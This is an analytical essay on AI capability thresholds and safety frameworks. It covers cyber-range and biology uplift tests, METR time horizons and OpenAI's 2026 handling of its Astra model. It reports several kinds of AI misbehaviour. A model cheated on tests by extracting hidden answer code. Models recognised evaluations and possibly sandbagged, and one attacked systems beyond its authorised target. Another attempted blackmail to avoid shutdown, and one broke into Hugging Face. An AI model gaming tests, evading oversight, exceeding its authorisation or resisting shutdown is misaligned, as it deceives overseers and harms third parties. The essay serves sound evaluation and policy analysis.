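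OpenAI's own network tests have a similar weakness. The company runs each scenario 16 times and counts it as a pass if the model succeeds at least once. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of runs would pass 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario about getting past a firewall, GPT-5.4 failed it and GPT-5.5 passed it. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at this, or it may have failed by chance.

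### Three runs in ten, then six

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulated network attack, in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). In May, it reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

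GPT-5.5 has three published results. OpenAI's system card gives 1 of 10, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 of 10, and AISI gave 3 of 10 in May. Anterola and colleagues use 2 of 10 but cite the system card, which gives 1.

The table below shows the 95 per cent confidence interval for each result, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is a standard choice for small samples.

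| Completed runs | Plausible true success rate | Reported for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | GPT-5.5 |
| 2 of 10 | 3–56% | GPT-5.5 |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | GPT-5.5; Claude Mythos Preview in April |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview |

All four intervals overlap. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, chance would produce a gap of at least three runs about 37 per cent of the time. There is better evidence that the newer version had improved from Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which includes industrial equipment. The earlier version couldn't complete it, and the newer one did in 3 of 10 runs.

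Cooling Tower also illustrates how little a failure can show. AISI pointed out in April that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Anyone who had treated the model as incapable of such an attack would have had to change their mind within about a month.

Counting steps gives testers more information than counting complete attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps, Opus 4.6 averaged 16, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. The first two never finished, but the rising average was a warning that some model soon would. Developers can't rely on such a warning for every ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a dangerous capability might appear at the same time as the easier ones expected to come before it, for example if one improvement in training produces both.

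### Why a threshold needs a budget

The models' results also depend on how much computing they can use during the attack. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

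A threshold such as "can complete this attack" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how many tokens the model can use. One company could test a model with 10 million tokens and honestly report that it is below the threshold, while another could test the same model with 100 million and honestly report that it is above. Anterola and colleagues would fix both the budget, at 100 million tokens, and the software that connects the model to its tools.

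Fixing the number of tokens makes test results comparable, but the number may not match what attackers can afford. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, found that on one set of long cyber tasks, each success cost 2.7 times as much on average with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.5, so an attacker could get 2.7 times as many successes for the same money with the newer model. A regulator could allow for this by setting the budget in dollars, based on what the attackers it is worried about could spend.

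The tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. This matters for a threshold like OpenAI's High level, part of which concerns attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says relevant tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend partly on how good the defenders are.

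### A rule that any success satisfies

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer must add safeguards once its model's completion rate on AISI's network is distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero because they don't want the decision to depend on one lucky run.

Requiring the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero doesn't work as intended, because any single success meets the requirement. The lower end is the success rate at which a model would do at least as well as it did only 2.5 per cent of the time. A model with a success rate of zero never succeeds, so one success always puts the lower end above zero. After 1 success in 10 runs it is 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or 0.25 per cent, and after 1 success in 1,000 runs it is 0.0025 per cent.

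The simpler rule, under which one success crosses the threshold, is attractive because a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps in the right order by accident. One success is therefore good evidence of the ability. However, the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would cross the threshold about 10 per cent of the time in 10 runs and 95 per cent of the time in 300. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would prefer fewer runs, so Anterola and colleagues are right to insist on fixing the number in advance.

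The rule needs a minimum rate above zero to guard against a lucky run. If the lower end of the interval had to be above 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in 10 runs to cross the threshold. GPT-5.5 would be below the threshold on two of its published results and above it on the third.

The stricter rule also misses dangerous models more often. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would get fewer than three successes in 10 runs about 68 per cent of the time. With 50 runs, it would need seven successes and would fall short about 10 per cent of the time. More runs reduce both errors, but each one uses 100 million tokens, which is expensive.

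### What novices managed in a laboratory

Biology thresholds are harder to test because they concern what a person can do with a model's help. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how to do them.

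The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 participants with models, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

This result doesn't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would succeed. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that a 90 per cent chance would have required about 440 people in each group.

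People with models did better on the less demanding measures. Sixty-nine per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, though this difference could be due to chance. More people in the model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

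Whether that estimate is reassuring depends on the threshold and the burden of proof. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it doubles the chance of success. The central estimate of 1.4 is below that, but the interval includes 2. If the uncertainty is roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the model at least doubles the chance of success. A developer could not use this result to show that its model was over the threshold, or to rule that out with 95 per cent confidence.

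We can also learn little from these results about how much a 2026 model could help. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and the models often made mistakes with DNA sequences. Newer models may make fewer. The participants also didn't use the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People may become better at using AI even if the models stay the same. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

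In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

The trial does show that we can't infer practical danger directly from a written test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer, where access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Claude Mythos 5.1's high score on virology questions is the same kind of evidence, so someone would have to repeat the laboratory trial with a model of that generation to learn how much it helps novices. The first trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so even a quick repetition would probably describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

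### When the model cheats

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The range was wide, but METR could still conclude that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

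More capable models solve so many of the tasks that the upper end of the range for their time horizon becomes very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

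The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs. R&D World gives all three values:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours (range 13–11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding the cheating attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

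Sol would fall below a 40-hour threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. None of the three rules is clearly right. If Sol cheated on a task it could also have solved honestly, counting the run as a failure underestimates its ability. If it cheated because the task was too hard, counting the run as a success overestimates its ability. The cheating is also evidence of skill, since a model that can find and exploit faults in a test may be able to do the same in other software. A developer could ask METR to rerun the tasks with the faults repaired, but a model this capable might find others.

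METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

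Longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but they don't show whether a model could replace a researcher. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's original tasks were too unlike real work. A computer could score all of them, none involved working with other people or agents, and mistakes rarely had serious consequences. METR itself had acknowledged these differences.

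Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These November results suggest that a model can be far ahead of most programmers on week-long coding tasks and still lack the judgement to replace the scientists in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, so a single time horizon can't measure both abilities.

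### Tests that are too easy

A test can no longer distinguish between models once they get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but the results understate what the new ones can do. A regulator that based a threshold on these figures would be measuring models whose performance had been deliberately restricted.

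The best models score at or near the maximum on other tests too. Anterola and colleagues rejected one popular cyber benchmark because the best models already scored about 93 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can build working exploits.

Once models pass an easy test, testers have to build a harder one. During the months this takes, a developer that follows the cautious rule will treat every new model as if it were over the threshold, while a developer that requires positive proof that a model is over the threshold will have nothing to stop it from proceeding.

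### Models that recognise a test

Better tests won't help if a model behaves differently during them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that developers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, measured how often GPT-5.5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment. OpenAI's system card reports that it did so in 22.1 per cent of samples, compared with 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures exclude any cases where a model recognised a possible test without mentioning it.

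The main worry in testing for a capability threshold is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50 per cent on one test, and it still answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. But in 52 per cent of those samples the model showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test, and it sometimes named sandbagging as what was being tested. It may have answered honestly because it never sandbags, or because it recognised that it was being tested for sandbagging.

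Tests of what a model is inclined to do have the same problem. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack systems outside their authorised target. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in 0 per cent. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, it could have a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent and still, by chance, show no failures in 50 cases.

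One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI took records of its own staff using coding models, had GPT-5.5 continue them from the middle, and simulated the responses of the outside systems. When another model was shown pairs of real and simulated records, it picked the real one 52.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This method is better suited to testing for everyday misbehaviour than for dangerous capabilities, because few ordinary records show anyone trying to build a weapon.

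### What would settle the dispute

Supporters and critics of these tests could agree in advance on what would change their minds. Before it sees the results, a developer could publish the test, the computing budget, the number of runs and how it will treat cheating. Hong and colleagues did something similar. They registered their main measure before the trial began, so nobody could later choose the one that made the models look safest or most dangerous. The people who assessed the samples also didn't know which group had produced them. METR could likewise state how it will score cheating before it tests the next model. This would guard against choosing a scoring rule to suit the results, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

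The testers also need independence and enough access. For its evaluation of Sol, METR had a version with fewer restrictions and could read the model's unedited reasoning, which is much more access than outsiders usually get. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public summary. A regulator could require the same access and let the testers publish everything except details that would help an attacker, without the developer's approval.

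Finally, somebody has to check whether the results predicted what happened after release. The research institute Epoch AI has compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, including sceptics' argument that the tests exaggerate the danger. They point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because a release with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would usually not cause one. OpenAI's safeguards may also have prevented some attacks.

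It would be better to check the tests against more common events. If a test suggests that a model makes a certain kind of intrusion five times cheaper, the developer could predict how many more such intrusions will occur within six months of release, and security companies could count them. After ten or twenty releases, it would be clear which tests had predicted real attacks. There are almost no biological attacks to count, so regulators would have to rely on larger laboratory trials with current models, run before those models go on sale.

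## What existing thresholds leave out of account

Better tests would still cover only the dangers a developer had decided to test for. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework. Tracking means testing for the capability before deployment and preparing safeguards in advance.

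| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What this can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Dangers that nobody can yet explain |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | Nuclear weapons, because much of the necessary information is classified |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | An attack that kills 500 people |
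| Net new | People with the tools of 2021 couldn't cause the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" | Harms that AI makes no larger, cheaper or easier to cause |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it | Gradual harms that society could still reverse |

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. Every threshold for a particular danger has this limitation. A shared limit on general capability would cover some of the gap, as would a gradual release that starts with a few users. OpenAI has a separate list of research categories for dangers it only partly understands. One of them is a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. The company studies this ability but has set no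 threshold for it, because it considers the threat models too immature.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list in 2025. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, are high. Nuclear weapons can obviously cause severe harm, so the difficulty of testing seems to have been a major reason for this decision. OpenAI still builds safeguards against requests for help with weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. A government with access to classified information could set a nuclear threshold and test models against it, so thresholds don't inherently have to leave this risk out.

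Harms that add up can meet the severity criterion more easily than it seems, because OpenAI doesn't require the damage to come from one event or state a period over which to count it. Anterola and colleagues estimated that the public release of a powerful model would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime, which would pass $200 billion within three years. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below the severe level. Its *Safety* page for October 2026, for example, lists new protections for teenagers and a report on disrupting "false front" operations. But the framework sets no level at which these lesser harms would lead the company to hold a model back.

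The requirement that a harm be new also excludes less than one might expect, because OpenAI counts a change in scale or cost as new. Fraud existed long before 2021, but a scammer couldn't then hold a million convincing conversations at once for a few pence each. Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

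The last criterion probably excludes the most. It leaves out slow changes to the labour market and to people's ability to make their own decisions, both of which Bengio and colleagues include among the risks of general-purpose AI. It makes sense to treat these risks differently if they develop slowly and society can reverse the harm, because governments can then wait for evidence and respond, whereas a test before release would have to predict years of social change. Taxes, retraining and unemployment insurance are also better suited to job losses than a limit on what a model can do. However, governments may not act, and people may come to depend on a technology so heavily that reversing the change is no longer realistic.

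### Persuasion

OpenAI's original framework included persuasion, and the company had promised at the time not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria and that many needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", but it didn't say which criteria they failed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and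 competed for a top prize of £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Letting the debaters practise against a model and study its replies didn't significantly improve their results. But when the model had to keep its messages as short as theirs and write them as slowly, its advantage disappeared. The models' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from putting more claims into a conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false.

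In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results make it hard to argue that persuasion can't be measured. Persuasion on this scale and at this cost is probably also new. It is less clear whether the harm would be severe and irremediable. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

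This supports the view that society can often recover from a bout of persuasion, but some decisions are final. If a chatbot persuades a voter the day before an election, she can't take her vote back a month later. Suppose a campaign's AI talks to 10 per cent of voters in the last week and switches 6 per cent of them from one candidate to the other. That moves 0.6 per cent of all votes, enough to overturn a lead of almost 1.2 points. A real campaign would find this difficult, since the participants in the study had volunteered and typically chatted for 14 minutes.

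OpenAI has other rules about persuasion. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. But when it updated the Model Spec in October 2026, the company said its current models didn't yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

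New laws have also partly brought the category back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, includes harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It has three capability tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than tests beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, because investigators can find a network of fake accounts that no test of the model would reveal.

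However, a developer could use a threshold to decide how much monitoring a model needs. Google DeepMind already has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so thresholds can cover it, and OpenAI chose to leave it out. OpenAI could reconsider as it rewrites the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The study suggests limiting the length and speed of a model's messages in political conversations as a safeguard. This would make the model less persuasive but also less informative.

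### Legal floors and small harms

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The laws' minimums are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's are "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Taken as 2,000 people and $200 billion, those are 40 and 200 times as high. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the laws but wouldn't count as severe under OpenAI's framework.

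OpenAI's governance framework nominally closes this gap by using much the same figures as the laws. But its middle tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's High thresholds almost word for word. One would expect a much lower limit on harm to lead to a lower limit on capability, since a less capable model may be enough to cause a smaller disaster. OpenAI may believe that smaller and larger disasters require the same capabilities, but it doesn't explain this.

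California's $1 billion floor applies to a single incident, so small losses can also exceed it in total without any one of them reaching it. According to figures that Anterola and colleagues cite, the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. The average loss was about $19,300, so a single incident would have to cause about 52,000 such losses to reach $1 billion. If a model made all these crimes 10 per cent more common, reported losses would rise by $1.66 billion a year, but no incident would necessarily meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

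This fault isn't inherent in thresholds, because legislators could count losses over a year instead. They would need a higher figure, since $1 billion is tiny compared with total losses from cybercrime, and they would have to estimate how much of the harm each model had caused. Other laws already cover some of this harm. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used AI, and a victim may be able to recover the money from a bank or through a court. But fraud laws deal mainly with the fraudster, who may be in another country, and generally don't require a developer to find out how much fraud its model makes possible.

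### When rivals' releases become the baseline

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer take account of the danger that rivals have already created. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's less careful release. The two most relevant conditions are that OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

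OpenAI included the requirement that its safeguards stay more protective than a rival's to avoid a race to the bottom, but a company could meet it and still weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival's stop 50. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until they stopped 51, they would still be more protective, but successful attempts would rise from 5 to 49 in every 100. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk.

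Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its requirements in response to a rival, but not when a rival's deployments influence this routine judgement. Outsiders might therefore never learn that a rival's carelessness had affected the result.

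Small increases also compound. Suppose an industry rule lets each release add 10 per cent to the risk that existed just before it. After ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level. Every developer can truthfully say that it added only 10 per cent, but the tenth release adds almost 24 per cent of the original risk because the baseline has grown. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline and capping the total. A cap of 1.5 times the original risk would allow four such releases (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), and the fifth developer would have to improve its safeguards or wait.

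Critics of marginal risk object that one developer's recklessness does not excuse another's. If a laboratory with poor security has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting an epidemic, nobody would accept its existence as a reason to let a second laboratory open with equally poor security.

Defenders reply that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use another that is just as good. Suppose 100 people want to use OpenAI's model for an attack, and 95 of them would switch to a rival's model if they couldn't get it. By withholding its model, OpenAI would stop at most five of them, while all its honest customers would lose something useful.

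Which side is right depends on whether a new model's danger replaces an existing model's or adds to it. The defenders' reply is convincing for misuse, provided the new model is no more capable than the old one and its release doesn't encourage other companies to relax their safeguards. The reply fails if a model might cause a disaster by itself, for example by escaping its developer's control. That danger is like the second laboratory, which adds almost as much risk as the first, raising the yearly chance of at least one epidemic from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent. OpenAI's clause covers all the company's tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, without distinguishing between these two kinds of danger.

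A developer can have thresholds without a clause like this. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, to decide whether a risk is new and whether a model gives novices too much help with biological weapons. The companies also recognise that one developer's caution achieves little alone. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as saying that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. If the law required all developers to have the same minimum safeguards, they would have fewer careless rivals to cite and less need for the clause. But the law wouldn't bind developers in other countries or affect dangerous models that people had already downloaded.

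### What restrictions cost

Thresholds can also cause harm by being too strict, since the resulting safeguards may block or delay useful work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risks. But OpenAI's framework doesn't limit how much legitimate work these measures may obstruct, and it doesn't require the company to measure the obstruction.

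The burdens on developers are the best documented. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tighter security standards also caused significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers, so a fixed budget allows about 17 per cent less work. Safety research was also affected, although OpenAI gave it priority when moving projects to more secure systems.

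The threshold was only one reason for these measures. They also followed an incident during testing in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements slow releases and said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

The harm that restrictions do to users is harder to document, because a biologist whose question a model refuses will usually look for the answer elsewhere. But even an accurate filter can block many legitimate questions if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million questions about biology a month, and 100 of them come from people planning an attack. A filter that stops 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the others will block 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 legitimate ones. This may well be worth it if it lowers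 the chance of an epidemic even slightly, but it is much harder to justify if attackers can easily get the same answers from another model.

In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same ability that makes a model dangerous. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped to exploit 588 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. If attackers without the model would discover 1 per cent of these each month, a three-month delay in giving it to the kernel's maintainers would let attackers find about 17 of them first. The maintainers therefore have a strong claim to early access, but releasing the model to everyone immediately could be worse than the delay, because attackers could then use it to find all 588.

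Developers can reduce these burdens by giving vetted users fewer restrictions. This probably works better for a large security company than for a volunteer who maintains free software or a biologist at a small university, who may have little time to apply and no institution to vouch for them. Competition also helps, because a company whose model refuses too many reasonable requests will lose customers, but it gives the company less reason to care about people who pay little or nothing.

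Capability thresholds describe only a danger, so they inevitably leave out the legitimate work that safeguards block or delay. The rules about safeguards could take this into account. A developer could publish the share of legitimate requests its filters block alongside the share of attacks they stop, and promise to decide on applications for vetted access within two weeks. Outsiders could then see whether it was blocking more legitimate work than it needed to.

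## Whether thresholds have changed what developers do

A threshold has changed what a developer does if the developer would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without a safety framework, so the evidence has to come from the details of each decision. If a company tests for a danger and soon after the result adds costly safeguards that address it, the company was probably following its framework. If it changes its practices after an embarrassing accident, the accident is usually the better explanation.

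### Safeguards for models that might be over a threshold

Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's biology threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". The safeguards were meant to prevent theft of the model's weights and universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden question.

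The threshold is the best explanation for this decision. No law required the protections, and they matched the danger the rule described. Anthropic also reported that the model would sometimes try to blackmail people it believed were shutting it down. This behavior probably alarmed the public more, but the company had no threshold for it and judged it wasn't a major new risk.

Google faced a similar decision about cyberattacks that spring. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold, and the company thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months. Google began putting a response plan in place, as its framework required, and said it had sped up work on safeguards. Outsiders could check less in this case because Google described preparations rather than a restriction.

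According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began preparing for its High threshold in biology in June 2025 and first treated a model as High in biology that July. It first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then, though it might have done some of this without the threshold, to protect its reputation.

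All three companies still released their models. The thresholds changed the conditions of release, and perhaps its timing.

### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt development

OpenAI's rule is much stricter at the Critical level. If a model reaches that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

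On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it gathered more evidence over the next few weeks. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

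OpenAI applied the higher level to Astra on 1 September, although it could have argued that Astra fell below the threshold. One way to cross the threshold is to build exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published evidence describes only a few systems. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the threshold seriously.

It is harder to say which of OpenAI's actions the threshold caused, because some of the company's other models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The table below lists the main measures and OpenAI's stated reasons for them, mostly from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

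| Measure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Stopping frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The attack and the Astra finding, according to the August announcement; the attack, according to the September one |
| Pausing Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements | The Astra finding |
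| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | The Astra finding |
| Limiting advanced cyber functions to selected testers | Astra's cyber capabilities |

The extra monitoring is the clearest effect of the threshold. OpenAI already required it for training and tests with tools if a model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all other uses of Astra with tools after determining on 7 August that the model might be Critical. The attack doesn't explain why the company singled out Astra on that date.

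Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt depends on how one reads the rule. The company continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter controls. It could say that it had specified the required controls and paused all work that did not meet them. It could also say that the rule applied only from 1 September, when it concluded that Astra was over the threshold, and that the safeguards were ready by then.

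But the framework also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and says they need additional safeguards during development. It adds that OpenAI expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". OpenAI didn't do this. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version. OpenAI therefore worked out what Critical safeguards should be while developing the model that needed them. It may have technically followed its rule, since an expectation isn't a promise, but it lost much of the benefit of deciding in advance.

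OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set a more definite limit. According to CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023), the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could further develop only those that scored "high" or below. This limit might not have blocked Astra, because good enough safeguards could have lowered its score. But OpenAI would have had to publish a score for the remaining risk, whereas now it need only say that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

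OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other software screens the requests that the model doesn't refuse. This is a real improvement, but without a published standard nobody outside the company can say whether it was enough.

### Six Critical models in twelve weeks

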